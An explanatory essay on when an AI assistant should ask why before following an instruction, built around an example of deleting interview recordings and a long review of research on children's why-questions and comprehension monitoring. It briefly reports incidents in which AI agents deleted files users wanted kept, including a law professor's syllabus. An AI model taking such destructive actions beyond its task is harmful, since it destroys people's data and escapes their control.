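# When an AI assistant should ask why before following an instruction

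## Instructions, their purposes and the questions an assistant can ask

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers or carries out instructions given in ordinary language. People seldom put everything they want into an instruction, and they often leave out the reason for it. The assistant then has to act on a guess or ask a clarifying question, which is any question meant to find out what the person wants. A clarifying question can be about a detail of the instruction or the reason for it.

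The same clear instruction can require different actions depending on its purpose. Suppose a manager tells an assistant to delete the recordings of last year's interviews. The company has one set of these interviews, in one folder, with dates on the files, so the meaning of the instruction is clear. If the manager wants to free up space on the shared drive, the assistant should keep the transcripts and backups, since the transcripts take up almost no room, the backups are on another machine, and somebody may need them. If the interviewees have withdrawn their consent, the assistant has to delete every copy, including the backups, the transcripts and even the clip that a colleague pasted into a training presentation.

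The purpose of the deletion is what the manager wants it to achieve. The manager's intent is broader and includes everything the manager wants from the instruction, including its purpose and any unstated details and limits. Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, makes similar distinctions for its own models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) separates a person's immediate desires (the specific thing they are asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally) from their final goals and from "background desiderata", which are standards a response should meet even if the person would never think to mention them. The manager's immediate desire is to have the recordings deleted. The final goal is to free space or to respect the interviewees' decision. A background standard might be that this year's recordings stay where they are.

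### Unclear words, missing details and missing reasons

If the company had recorded both job interviews and customer interviews last year, the manager's instruction would be ambiguous, because its words would have more than one plausible meaning. *LHAW* (2026), a paper on long tasks with missing information, defines ambiguity in much this way: a request has several valid interpretations, and each leads to a different but possibly complete answer. There is a fairly concrete way to check for it. In work that turns ordinary language into database queries or tool calls, as *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) describes it, researchers can write out each reading as a separate program. Two readings, two programs. (Vagueness is something else. "The old recordings" has one meaning, but no sharp line marks where a recording becomes old.)

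An underspecified instruction leaves out information that the assistant needs to carry it out as the person wants. "Delete the recordings when the retention period ends" is underspecified if nobody has told the assistant how long the period is. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) describes one kind of gap in the sentence itself, where an expression lacks a component that normally goes with it, such as the length of a retention period. The paper also counts words with several possible meanings or referents as underspecified, whereas *LHAW* treats ambiguity and underspecification separately. Separating them makes it easier to choose a question, because the assistant can ask which reading of an ambiguous instruction the person meant, or ask for the information missing from an underspecified one.

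The manager's actual instruction shows neither fault. It gives one program, which is to find the files in this folder with last year's dates and delete them, and running that program produces no error message. *LHAW* sorts gaps by letting agents attempt the task and comparing the states in which they finish, and calls a gap outcome-critical if the agents consistently fail because of it. Agents with the manager's order might well all delete the same files and finish in the same state. The comparison would then not reveal the gap unless whoever scored them already knew about the withdrawn consent. The assistant faces a causal gap, which is missing information about why something happens or what an action is for.

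An unknown purpose can make an instruction underspecified, even when the wording gives no hint of it. The manager never said what to do with the backups, which leaves a gap if backups exist and the reason for the instruction determines what should happen to them. If there are no other copies, both purposes call for the same act, and the instruction is complete even if the assistant doesn't know what it is for. So an unknown purpose matters only when knowing it would change what the assistant should do.

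Whether an instruction's purpose is clear also depends on what the assistant already knows. *What Is a Clarification?* describes a method, APA, that treats ambiguity in the same way, as dependent on a particular model's knowledge. An assistant that has just read the interviewees' emails already has the information it would ask for.

### Kinds of question

*A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications* (2021) describes one of several schemes for classifying clarifying questions. In this scheme, Ginzburg, Purver and colleagues group the questions by what stopped the hearer from understanding. The hearer may have missed the words ("What did you say?"), may be unsure what the speaker is asking ("Are you asking if Bo Smith left?"), or may not know whom a name refers to ("Who is Bo?"). A hearer who has none of these problems with the manager's order may still not know why the manager gave it.

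Other schemes classify questions by what the asker needs. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) reports one for question-and-answer websites, in which some questions request more information ("What OS are you using?") and others check a guess ("Are you on a 64-bit system?"). For web search, it separates questions about which thing a query refers to from questions about preference, which help identify a more precise need.

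A why-question is better defined by what it asks for, which is a cause, a purpose or a justification, than by its wording. "What do you need the space for?" asks for a purpose without using the word "why", and "Why don't I start with January?" is only a suggestion. Annotators for *How Should Agents Ask Questions For Situated Learning?* (2021) instead labelled the questions in a set of dialogues by form, which put "why" in one class with "who", "where" and "how".

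Most questions an assistant might ask about an instruction are of four kinds: "Which of these do you mean?", "What value should this detail take?", "Shall I go ahead?" and "Why do you want this?" The table gives the manager's likely answers.

| The assistant's question | Answer if the drive is full | Answer if interviewees have withdrawn consent |
|---|---|---|
| Do you mean the job interviews or the customer interviews? | The customer interviews | The customer interviews |
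| Should the backups go too? | No | Yes |
| Shall I go ahead and delete the recordings? | Yes | Yes |
| Why do you want them gone? | We are out of space | The people in them have withdrawn consent |

The question about job or customer interviews has the same answer under both purposes. The assistant needs to ask it if the company has two sets of recordings, but can't learn anything about the backups from the answer.

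Asking for approval can also fail to reveal that an assistant has misunderstood an instruction's purpose, although it is the kind of question developers most readily build into a product. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes a programming assistant, Claude Code, that can read files without approval by default but must ask a person before it changes code or systems. Such a check can catch a wrong folder, but not a wrong purpose when the proposed step is correct but incomplete. A manager who approves deleting a folder, for example, may never learn that the assistant meant to leave the backups alone. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, raises another problem, which is that people who have to confirm every trivial action may start to confirm everything automatically.

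Asking about the backups distinguishes the two cases and settles what to do with the backups. It doesn't settle what to do with the transcripts or the clip in the training presentation, and the assistant can't ask about the clip unless it knows the clip exists. An assistant that knows the interviewees have withdrawn consent has reason to look for copies that nobody has mentioned. But the manager may answer a why-question with "because I want them gone", or may take it as a challenge to the order.

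### When the assistant can act

Most current assistants run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue the text it is given. Developers train it further on conversations, in which it writes the assistant's part. A language model by itself produces only text. An agent is a language model that can also call other programs, known as tools, to do things such as search a folder, send an email or delete a file. The model writes a request to a tool, receives the result in the conversation and chooses its next step. It may repeat this many times before a person looks at what it has done.

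A misreading, or acting on a wrong belief about the person's intent, is usually more serious in an agent than in a chatbot. If the manager asks a chatbot how to delete recordings and it assumes the wrong reason, the manager can notice when reading the answer that it leaves out the backups. An agent with the same wrong belief will have changed the drive before the manager reads anything. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

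AI agents have deleted data that people wanted to keep. Habbe (2026), in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, reports that a developer wanted to clear junk that was taking up disk space, and an assistant deleted 700 gigabytes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Claude was supposed to renumber pages but deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and the current syllabus of William Baude, a professor at the University of Chicago, who later recovered the files through Dropbox. These incidents show what is at stake when an agent can delete files, but they are weak evidence that an assistant should ask why before following an instruction. The developer's purpose was known, and it is hard to think of a reason for renumbering pages that would require deleting them. OpenAI treats mistakes in carrying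 out a task as a separate risk from misunderstanding it, and Baude's case looks more like a mistake in carrying out the task, which a question about its purpose would be unlikely to have prevented.

### What an assistant can do instead of asking

Developers do not want their assistants to ask about everything. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask in cases of genuine ambiguity, but they list asking more than necessary on simple tasks among the faults that make an assistant annoying. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a model that is supposed to fill in missing details by itself when it works as an agent, while keeping careful control over its effects on the world. The 2025 specification has the model weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and in most cases make an attempt first. (OpenAI revised the specification in August 2026, but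 the main changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) name lie elsewhere, in matters such as conversations with teenagers and questions with false premises.)

Looking the answer up is often easiest. OpenAI wants its models to check the context, the user's files and the web before asking the user. In the manager's case, the assistant might learn the purpose from an IT department message about a full drive or from an interviewee's letter. But if both arrived in the same week and the assistant found only one, it could infer the wrong purpose.

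An assistant can also guess silently, as employees often do. Askell and colleagues imagine an airline that instructs its customer-service assistant never to discuss the weather and gives no reason. A new employee would probably suppose that the airline does not want to seem to be predicting delays, and would follow the instruction without asking. But nobody can inspect a silent guess. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents' responses to underspecified requests into three categories: the agent asks, it states an assumption and proceeds, or it shows no sign of having recognised that anything was missing. The last category includes both silent guesses and the responses of agents that noticed nothing. The manager cannot tell the two apart either. If the assistant deletes only the recordings and reports "Done", the manager may assure the interviewees that no copies remain.

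An assistant that guesses the purpose of an instruction can state its assumption in one sentence so that the user can correct it: "I deleted the recordings and kept the transcripts and backups, assuming you needed the space." When a user asks about colleges in Rochester, OpenAI wants the model to answer for the city in New York and mention that there are others, and considers it a fault to stop and ask which Rochester the user means. That seems right for a list of colleges, where a wrong guess wastes a few seconds. When the task is deletion, whether a wrong guess can be corrected depends on what the assistant assumed. A manager who sees that it wrongly assumed a storage problem can tell it to delete the rest, but if it wrongly assumed that someone had withdrawn consent, it has already deleted the backups and the correction comes too late.

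An assistant can take an action that the person can undo, and accept correction afterwards. If a user asks OpenAI's model to clean up an inbox, it should offer to archive old promotional emails, so that the user can recover them, and to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. Similarly, the manager's assistant could move the recordings into a recycle folder for a month. This guards against the worst mistake, but during that month the recordings still exist and still take up space, so the assistant has served neither purpose.

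The assistant can also decline all or part of an instruction. It might delete the recordings but refuse to touch the backups, without explaining why. Askell and colleagues allow Claude to keep its reasons for declining to itself, but want it to be open about not helping. A manager who knows about a partial refusal can easily put it right.

In practice, an assistant can combine these options with each other and with questions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a whole business trip booked. The assistant writes out its plan, including a spending limit and an assumed preference for non-stop flights, and asks once for corrections and approval. An assistant could handle the manager's order the same way, by listing what it would delete and what it would keep. But the manager would then have to spot the error in the list, which would include only the copies the assistant had thought of.

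### When the reason is worth asking for

This leaves the case where an assistant has an instruction clear enough to act on but does not know its purpose. When does asking about the purpose bring the result closer to the person's intent than asking about a detail or not asking at all, and by enough to justify the time and trouble of the question?

Part of the answer depends on consequences and probabilities, which an assistant can at least try to estimate. But it won't try unless it notices that the reason is missing, and this is easy to miss in the manager's order, which is plainly worded and concerns a single program. Young children have a similar difficulty when adults tell them things without saying why. Psychologists have tested when children notice such gaps and what they ask, but how far the findings apply to an assistant that learned from text is an open question.

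## What makes young children ask why

Until about age two and a half, children mostly ask for simple facts, such as what something is called or where a ball has gone. Then they begin to ask how and why. In *Children's questions* (2007), Chouinard counted every question that four children asked in recordings of their talk at home, made between the ages of fourteen months and just over five years. According to ASCD's *What Children Learn from Questioning* (2015), an article for teachers, the children asked about 25,000 questions in more than 200 hours, or one to three a minute while talking with a familiar adult. About two thirds were requests for information, while others were practical ("Can you fix this for me?"). The children asked for an explanation about 25 times an hour, often about ordinary things, such as why butter doesn't stay on top of hot toast.

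Published figures for how many questions young children ask per hour differ, mainly because writers count different things. *Question, Explanation, Follow-Up* (Kurkul and Corriveau, 2017) cites a figure of 76 from Chouinard's monograph, which covers only questions that seek information. *Questions and some answers about young children's questions* cites the same monograph for rates that sometimes exceed 100, apparently for questions of every kind. The two figures are compatible, since 25,000 questions in 200 hours is about 125 an hour, and two thirds of that is a little over 80. Cambridge University Press' *Children and adults questions matter for cognitive development* (2020) gives 72 without specifying the kind of question. *Young Children's Directed Question Asking in Preschool Classrooms* attributes the figure of 76 to parents' diaries of their children's questions. Chouinard did collect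 diaries from 68 parents, but partly to catch rare and striking questions, so they seem an unlikely basis for an hourly rate.

These rates describe hours of talk with a familiar adult at home, so multiplying them by the length of a child's day would be a mistake. Kurkul and Corriveau's own recordings of 37 four-year-olds contained 1,072 questions, or about 29 per child, although each child wore a microphone for about five hours over two days (the count excludes time at school). ASCD reports that children ask far fewer questions at nursery school than at home. In a study published in 1979, the psychologist Edwin Susskind observed classrooms of older children and found that a whole class asked only three or four questions an hour. Children presumably know no more at school than at home, so a lack of knowledge can't be the only reason they ask.

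### Whether children want the explanation

Children could be asking "why?" just to keep a parent talking, so a high rate of asking doesn't show that they want the answers. According to ASCD, James Sully and Jean Piaget, who wrote about children's questions in 1896 and 1926, thought that young children assume everything has a purpose, so a child who asks why the wind blows wants to know what good it does.

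In *Preschoolers' Search for Explanatory Information Within Adult-Child Conversation* (2009; figures as reported by Live Science), Frazier, Gelman and Wellman tested whether children want explanations by looking at what they do after an adult replies. If children wanted only attention, any friendly reply should satisfy them. The researchers began with more than 580 transcripts of six children aged two to four talking at home with parents, siblings and visitors. The children asked over 3,100 how- and why-questions about causes, such as "How can snakes hear if they don't have ears?", and adults gave an explanation about 37% of the time. Children were more than four times as likely to ask a follow-up question after an explanation as after a reply that explained nothing. When they didn't get an explanation, they were more than twice as likely to repeat the original question.

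The result is hard to interpret because the adults in these transcripts chose which questions to answer with an explanation. A parent may explain more to a child who is already absorbed in a subject, and that child would probably have kept asking anyway. Frazier and her colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they controlled the replies. They showed 42 children aged three to five some odd things: a box of crayons that were all red, a puzzle with a piece that didn't fit, and a storybook about a child who pours orange juice on his cereal. When a child asked "Why did he do that?", the adult gave either an explanation ("He thought it was milk in the pitcher") or a non-explanation ("I like to put milk on my cereal"). Both replies are friendly, on topic and eight words long, but only the first gives a reason.

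The children agreed, nodded or said "oh" after nearly 30% of explanations and just under 13% of non-explanations. They asked the original question again after more than 20% of non-explanations, but after only about 1% of explanations. They were also more likely to ask follow-up questions after an explanation, according to New America's *Why Ask Why?*. The difference in re-asking is probably the most informative, because a child may nod out of politeness, but one who repeats the question is evidently not satisfied with the reply. Still, most non-explanations did not lead a child to ask again, and some children offered their own explanation instead.

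The group of 42 children was small, and Medical Xpress' *When preschoolers ask questions, they want explanations* (2009) cautions that the findings don't generalise to all children. Frazier and her colleagues also studied only middle-class families. Kurkul and Corriveau checked the result in recordings of everyday talk from families, about half of whom had low incomes and little education. Children persisted, by disagreeing or repeating the question, in 33 of the 97 cases where a caregiver didn't explain what they had asked about, but in only 1 of the 38 cases where the caregiver did.

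The other half of the earlier result held up less well. Kurkul and Corriveau grouped agreement, follow-up questions and added details into one category. For how- and why-questions, these reactions were no more common after explanations (6 of 38) than after unsatisfactory replies (20 of 97). Children did not react to 27 of the 38 explanations. At home, children usually seem to stop asking once they get a good explanation.

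Children from poorer families persisted about as often as the others after an unsatisfactory reply, but they hardly ever made up an explanation of their own. They did so in 1 of 40 cases, against 15 of 57 among middle-class children. Their caregivers also explained less, giving explanations in about 21% of their replies to causal questions, against 40% for middle-class caregivers. These recordings were already more than thirty years old when Kurkul and Corriveau analysed them, and the numbers in each category are small. They do suggest that persistence is not peculiar to middle-class homes, at least in the United States. (Most research on children's questions comes from Western, industrialised societies, as Gauvain and colleagues (2013) point out, and customs about asking adults differ between cultures.)

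### What children accept as an answer

Ronfard, Zambrana and colleagues (2018), in *Question-asking in childhood*, point out that someone who asks why expects an explanation rather than a name, but may not know whether it will be a cause or a purpose. Sully and Piaget were partly right about children's preferences, since experiments have found that young children do favour explanations that appeal to a purpose, although the preference weakens with age.

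Frazier, Gelman and Wellman (2016), in *Young Children Prefer and Remember Satisfying Explanations*, studied how finely children judge the answers they get and what they remember of them. With help from 67 adults, they prepared replies containing different amounts of explanation, then tried them on 69 children aged four and five. The children were dissatisfied with non-explanations and satisfied with explanations, and their satisfaction varied with how much a reply explained. When asked later, they typically could not recall the non-explanations but remembered the explanations well, and how well depended on how much information the explanation contained. These results would be expected if the children were looking for explanations and remembered the ones they found. But a reply that makes sense of a strange event may also be easier to remember than one that doesn't, whoever asked for it.

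Young children are less good at spotting a reply that sounds like an explanation but adds nothing. When a child in Kurkul and Corriveau's recordings asked "Why didn't you like them?", the caregiver answered that she had decided she didn't like them. In *Children's success at detecting circular explanations and their interest in future learning*, six-year-olds chose non-circular explanations over circular ones more often than chance, but less reliably than eight- and ten-year-olds did. The manager who answers a why-question with "because I want them gone" is also giving a circular explanation, which tells the assistant nothing new about the backups.

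### Surprise as a trigger

Frazier and her colleagues used surprising things to get children to ask questions. In *Inconsistency With Prior Knowledge Triggers Children's Causal Explanatory Reasoning*, Legare, Gelman and Wellman (2010) tested whether surprise has this effect. Children might instead prefer to explain events they already understand, much as adults tend to look for information that supports what they believe. The researchers showed children an expected and an unexpected event at the same time and noted which one they explained first.

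Each child sat in front of two wooden boxes that could light up. The experimenter showed that one kind of block, a "starter", lit a box when it touched the top, and that another kind, a "do-nothing", had no effect. A second adult was actually working the lights with a hidden switch. The experimenter then put a new starter and a new do-nothing on the two boxes at once. Both boxes lit up in one test, despite the do-nothing, and both stayed dark in another, despite the starter. (Another version used "stoppers", which turned off lit boxes.) Because the two boxes in each test started and ended in the same state, a child had no reason to single one out except that it had not responded to its block as expected.

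After each test, the experimenter asked "Why did that happen?" without indicating which box the question was about. In the first study, 48 children aged three to five explained the unexpected result first in 80% of the tests, compared with about half expected by chance. The names might explain this result, since a "starter" that doesn't start anything contradicts its own name. A second study, with 32 children aged three and four, used the nonsense names "toma" and "blicket", and the figure was 76%. Neither study found a significant effect of age on which result children explained first.

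Children also explain things that don't surprise them. In a trial before the tests, when every block worked as it should, they tended to explain the box that had changed, and in the first study they explained it first 71% of the time. In the tests, they often explained the expected result as well, and a clash with expectation mostly affected which result they explained first. Across the first study, they gave some explanation for 99% of the unexpected results and 68% of the expected ones.

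In these experiments an adult asked the why questions, so the results show directly what children choose to explain, but only indirectly what they would ask about on their own. Legare and colleagues partly address this limitation with evidence from the roughly one-third of children in each study who started explaining before the experimenter asked anything. Their spontaneous explanations also dealt with the unexpected result first, in 81% of cases in the first study and 90% in the second, so these children were not just trying to work out what the experimenter wanted to hear.

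But children may offer an explanation instead of asking for one. The children decided that a block had run out of batteries, or that a supposed do-nothing was "really a starter". These ideas were sensible, but all of them were wrong, because the real cause was the adult with the switch, whom no child mentioned. A child who has thought of dead batteries may not feel that anything is missing. Legare and colleagues note that children often think they understand things when they do not. An assistant that supposes the shared drive is full is in much the same position, since it has a good explanation for the manager's order and no obvious reason to look for another.

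A light box also differs from an instruction, which somebody gives for their own reasons. A later study, *Young children revise explanations in response to new evidence*, comes a little closer to the case of instructions. Children were again more likely to explain an inconsistent outcome first when the outcome was psychological, and they revised their explanations when they got new evidence. The 80 children in the light-box study were mostly White, from middle-class families in a Midwestern university town.

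### Why missing information is not enough

Surprise is unlikely to explain every why-question. A child who asks why butter melts on hot toast has probably watched it melt many times. Liquin and Lombrozo's *Explanation-Seeking Curiosity in Childhood* defines explanation-seeking curiosity as the drive to learn how or why something is the case, and describes several triggers besides surprise.

Children come across far more unexplained things than they have time to look into, so not knowing the reason for something can't be enough to make them look for it. Liquin and Lombrozo cite an experiment in which children aged five to nine explored further after some kinds of uninformative evidence but not others, even though information was missing in each case. Ronfard and colleagues make a similar point about questions, which they think begin when somebody realises that information is both lacking and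 needed. Chouinard's work seems to include an example. She studied 112 pairs of parents and children as they walked through one of three zoos, which had live animals, drawings of animals or three-dimensional replicas. Children who saw drawings or replicas were less likely to ask deep questions about biology than those who saw live animals, though they probably didn't already know more about how the animals lived.

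Liquin and Lombrozo sort the cues that do start a search into three groups. First-person cues, such as surprise and novelty, depend on what the child already believes. The light-box results belong in this group, as do experiments in which infants prefer to explore an object that has just done something unexpected. Some researchers think moderate surprise works better than extreme surprise, because a child may be unable to make sense of a very strange event. Infants do pay most attention to moderately predictable patterns, but researchers haven't yet tested whether the idea applies to explanations.

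Third-person cues come from other people. Preschoolers explore a new toy for longer if they have just seen an adult look surprised while playing with it. They also explore more, and discover more of what the toy can do, after an adult asks them a question the adult can already answer. Liquin and Lombrozo give "Why did that happen?" as an example of an adult's question that can act as a cue. The experimenter asked the same question in front of the light boxes, which makes it harder still to know how many of the children would have wondered about the boxes on their own.

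Adults can also discourage a search. When an adult teaches children something directly, the children explore less of what the adult didn't mention. Preschoolers also tend not to check a surprising claim from a reliable source, whereas elementary school children do. Listeners may likewise fail to question instructions, which usually come from someone they have reason to trust.

Future-oriented cues concern what the child expects to do with the answer. In one task, four- and five-year-olds were more likely to explore an unknown reward than a known one only when what they learned would help with a later choice. But reward doesn't fully explain children's curiosity. In another study, which offered no reward for knowing, children were more curious about how things might have turned out when they had controlled the outcome than when they could not have caused it.

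Chouinard showed more directly that young children can put questions to use. She told 67 four-year-olds to work out which of two things was in a box, and let half of them ask questions. Those who could ask were significantly more likely to get it right. They were as likely to ask questions that drew on what they knew about the objects ("Does it purr?") as questions about appearance ("Is it purple?"), even though appearance was the quick way to tell the objects apart. None of these are why-questions, but they do show that a four-year-old who has a decision to make can pick out information that will settle it.

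The evidence for the three cues is uneven. Much of it concerns how long children look at or play with something, and Liquin and Lombrozo draw on studies of curiosity in general as well as curiosity about explanations. They say further research is needed to show which cues lead to which behaviour. A child who wants an explanation may also prefer to try things out instead of asking. By the age of six, children tend to ask about things they can't observe and directly explore the things they can. Another person's reason for wanting something is hard to observe, so it ought to be a natural thing to ask about.

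Even then, a child may notice the gap, want the answer and say nothing. According to Ronfard and colleagues, children decide whether to ask by weighing how valuable the answer is, whether anybody nearby is likely to know it, whether asking would be embarrassing, and whether there is a quicker way to find out. This may be part of why children ask so much less at nursery school, where a teacher has a dozen others to attend to.

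### What could reveal a causal gap in an instruction

On this evidence, a child detects a causal gap when something contradicts the child's expectations, when someone else's reaction points to the gap, or when the child can foresee a use for the reason. The first two cues are almost absent from the manager's order to delete last year's interview recordings, because people often delete old files and nobody in the example looks puzzled. An assistant that relied on surprise would question an order to delete this morning's recordings but carry out the actual order without asking why.

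The remaining reason to ask why is that the assistant expects to use the answer. An assistant that is already wondering what to do with the backups can use the reason for the order, even though the order is unremarkable. But it has to think of the backups by itself, which takes more than reacting to something odd. The four-year-olds with the box didn't have to look ahead, because Chouinard had told them what they needed to find out.

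There is better evidence for how children check an answer than for what makes them ask. The finding that children ask again comes from an experiment with controlled replies, and Kurkul and Corriveau found similar persistence in a more varied group of families. A child who hears "I like to put milk on my cereal" and asks again must have some idea of what the reply should have contained. An assistant could likewise check whether the manager's reply is enough to decide what to do with the backups.

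In nearly all the experiments, however, children could see the strange thing, such as a glowing box or a boy pouring juice on his cereal, and they had seen enough boxes or breakfasts to know what normally happens. Someone who receives an instruction may have only its words to go on, and young children often fail to notice when an instruction leaves out something they need.

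## How children miss gaps in what they are told

In a study published in 1977, the psychologist Ellen Markman asked children in the first three grades, aged about six to nine, to help her improve the instructions for a new card game. Each player would have a pile of lettered cards. Both players would turn over their top card and see who had the special card, then do the same with the next card. Whoever had the most cards at the end would win. Markman never told the children what made a card special. She also gave them instructions for a magic trick, which left out something equally important.

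Markman then asked the children, a little more pointedly each time, whether anything was wrong. Third-graders noticed with little prompting. Many first-graders saw nothing wrong until they tried to carry out the instructions. They did better when Markman demonstrated the steps while describing them. She concluded that the younger children had listened without thinking through what each step would involve. A child who imagines turning over a card and looking for the special one soon wonders what the special card looks like.

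Psychologists use the term comprehension monitoring for checking whether you have understood what you were told. Markman's first-graders were older than the children who picked out the light box that didn't work as expected, and had presumably been asking why for years. But the card game sounded like any other, so nothing about it contradicted what they expected.

Trying to play helped the first-graders notice the missing rule because the game came to a halt. An assistant following the manager's order to delete last year's interview recordings could delete every file in the folder without getting stuck, and so without learning that it should have deleted the backups too. Instead, it would have to imagine what happens afterwards, when the manager either copies new files onto the drive or writes to the interviewees to say that nothing is left.

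### Storing, inferring and comparing

Older children have similar trouble with texts that contradict themselves. In *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, Markman (1979) gave third- to sixth-graders short essays that each contained an inconsistency. One essay said that there is no light at the bottom of the ocean, and then said that some fish there recognise their food by its colour. Some versions stated that fish can't see colours in the dark, and others left the children to work that out. The children noticed explicit contradictions more often than implicit ones, but even 12-year-olds judged a sizeable share of the essays to make sense.

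Poor memory didn't explain why the children missed the problems, because they could recall the information when Markman asked about it. They could also draw the inferences, and they weren't generally reluctant to question the experimenter. In further studies, Markman had children repeat the conflicting sentences, so that they had both in mind at once, and warned them that there was a problem to find.

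Her explanation is that noticing an inconsistency takes several steps. The child has to remember what the text says about the light, infer that the fish can't see colours, keep that conclusion in mind until the sentence about food, and compare the two. Children of this age can do all of this, but they don't do it spontaneously.

The third-graders found the gap in the card game fairly easily, while 12-year-olds let contradictory essays pass, even though a missing piece of information ought to be harder to spot than a contradiction. Both halves of a contradiction are in the text, but a listener who hears an incomplete instruction has to imagine the finished task and work out what it would need. The two studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but one likely reason for the result is that people use the rules of a game to play it, whereas they don't have to do anything with a paragraph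 about fish. Children also seem more inclined to look for information when they can foresee a use for it.

### Something to compare with

Children notice an omission more readily when they have a complete version to compare it with. Atlas of Science's *Stanford scholars analyze children's ability to detect 'sins of omission'* (2017) describes four experiments by Hyowon Gweon and Mika Asaba, who tested whether children notice when teaching is true but incomplete. The children first learned that one toy had one function and another had four. They then watched videos of two puppets teaching the Sesame Street character Elmo about the toys. Each puppet showed Elmo one function, which was all the first toy could do but left out three of the second toy's functions.

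Six- and seven-year-olds gave the incomplete teacher a lower rating, whichever video they saw first. Four- and five-year-olds did so only if they had seen the complete teacher first. When four-year-olds watched both teachers back to back and then rated them, 72% preferred the complete one in either order. Gweon suggests that young children may think a "helpful" teacher is a nice or funny one until they have seen a teacher who teaches everything. If so, the separate ratings partly measured what the children thought "helpful" meant, and underestimated their ability to notice an omission.

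In another respect, the experiments made the task easier than it is for someone who receives an incomplete instruction. The children already knew about the other three functions, so they could see what the puppet had left out. Elmo had seen only the demonstration, so his position is closer to that of the manager's assistant.

Children also judge circular explanations better when they have something to compare them with. Six-year-olds can usually pick the better explanation from a pair, but someone who asks a question normally gets only one answer. In the first study of *Children's success at detecting circular explanations and their interest in future learning*, Mills, Danovitch and their colleagues therefore also had 53 children aged six, eight and ten rate explanations one at a time, on a scale from two thumbs down to two thumbs up. One question was why pangolins climb trees. A real explanation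 was that they eat insects that live there, and a circular one was that there are trees around for them to climb.

The ten-year-olds were the only group that rated circular explanations below the middle of the scale. Eight-year-olds rated them lower than real explanations, but not below the middle. Six-year-olds did not reliably rate the two differently. Among them, 30% succeeded only with pairs of explanations and 15% only with single explanations. The scale may have been part of their problem, since as a group they didn't reliably mark down a plainly irrelevant explanation either. In a second study, which used questions about how things work, six-year-olds did rate circular explanations lower, though by a smaller margin than older children.

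At the end of the first study, the children could take home as many cards with facts about the animals as they liked. Among the eight- and ten-year-olds, those who had rated the circular explanations lower tended to take more cards (a correlation of −0.43, from about 30 children). These more critical children may simply have been more curious, rather than trying to fill the gaps they had noticed, since they didn't take only the cards for animals whose explanations had been circular, and some took all eight. In the second study, with 87 children, differences in verbal intelligence alone could not account for the link between ratings and cards taken.

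### Guessing when the words fit two things

Young children may notice that something is wrong without doing anything about it. In a study that Flavell, Speer and their colleagues published in 1981, five- and six-year-olds followed ambiguous instructions for building a model. They paused and looked puzzled, but tended to say they knew what the speaker meant and avoided asking. Willingham (2020) cites the study to support the claim that even kindergartners show that they know when they do or don't understand. Beck, Robinson and Freeth (2007), in *Can children resist making interpretations when uncertain?*, cite it as an example of children's overconfidence.

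Both descriptions seem fair. Other studies found the same split between what children do and what they say. For example, five-year-olds took longer to start looking for a toy in a dolls' house when a clue fitted more than one hiding place. Willingham points out that in conversation the speaker also checks whether the listener is following, while a reader has to do this alone. An adult who sees that a child looks puzzled can add the missing detail before the child asks, but a manager who types an order to an assistant has only the assistant's words and actions to judge by.

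Beck and colleagues tested whether children could at least wait when they were unsure. They hid a toy in one of three envelopes and gave a clue, such as "It's blue". The clue was enough to identify the right envelope if only one was blue, but not if two were. The child could move a doll to an envelope straight away, or stand it beside a second clue to wait. Waiting had no penalty, since the experimenter would read out the second clue anyway, but the child could not change a choice once made.

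Among the seven- and eight-year-olds, 95% correctly chose whether to wait or move in at least three of the four trials, compared with only 44% of the five- and six-year-olds. The experimenters made sure that any guess after an ambiguous clue was wrong. Even so, all but one of the children who guessed on the first ambiguous trial guessed again on the second.

These children were generally willing to admit ignorance. Before the game, 45 of the 52 said they didn't know what was inside an unmarked box, some after a second prompt, and the analysis left out the seven who claimed to know. They had trouble when they knew part of the answer. In a second experiment, children were slightly better at holding back when they had learned nothing useful than when they had narrowed four pictures down to two. An incomplete instruction also gives partial information. The manager's order specifies the folder,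 the year and what to do with the files, which is probably enough to make it seem complete.

Children might know that they are guessing and think the game calls for a guess, which is plausible because choosing the wrong envelope does no harm. Beck and colleagues think this unlikely on the whole, since young children in other studies also call ambiguous messages clear, insist that the speaker said enough and blame the listener when communication fails. They concede that they cannot tell from their own data whether a child thought guessing was appropriate or had given up on the clues.

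Another objection is that children trust adults to have said enough. Adults usually have, so the trust is sensible, but it would lead children to fail a test in which an adult deliberately leaves something out. That could explain why children blame the listener. It explains less well why they moved the doll, since waiting didn't require them to criticize anyone and the experimenter had told them that they would sometimes need the next clue. Markman had also invited children to help her improve the instructions for the card game, and the older children who missed contradictions in her essays were willing to question her. Trust in adults probably lowers children's scores when they have to call an adult's message inadequate, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern.

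The second experiment suggests a different difficulty, deciding what to do when unsure. The experimenter slowly uncovered a picture, and 39 children aged about six had to stamp the matching picture on their own sheet as soon as they knew which one it was. They did well. They had been told to wait until they knew, so they didn't have to choose between waiting and guessing. Giving children someone to ask, however, does not seem to help. In an earlier study that Beck and colleagues review, a doll left an unclear message about where she was going swimming. Five- and six-year-olds who could ask a shopkeeper which way she went did no better than those who could only say that they couldn't tell.

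### Finding a question that closes the gap

A child who has noticed a gap and decided to ask still needs a good question. Psychologists usually study how children choose questions with versions of twenty questions. The player can test one possibility at a time ("Was he late because a dog chased him?") or rule out several together ("Did it have something to do with a dog?"). Broader questions usually have higher expected information gain, which means their answers are likely to remove more uncertainty.

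In *Children adapt their questions to achieve efficient search*, Ruggeri and Lombrozo (2015) used the game to study how children look for a cause. They told 174 children and young adults in Livorno, Italy, that a man had been late for work and showed them ten cards with possible reasons. Participants had to find the right one with as few yes-or-no questions as possible. Broad questions made up 23% of the questions asked by children aged about 7, 20% of those asked by children aged about 10, and 51% of those asked by 17-year-olds.

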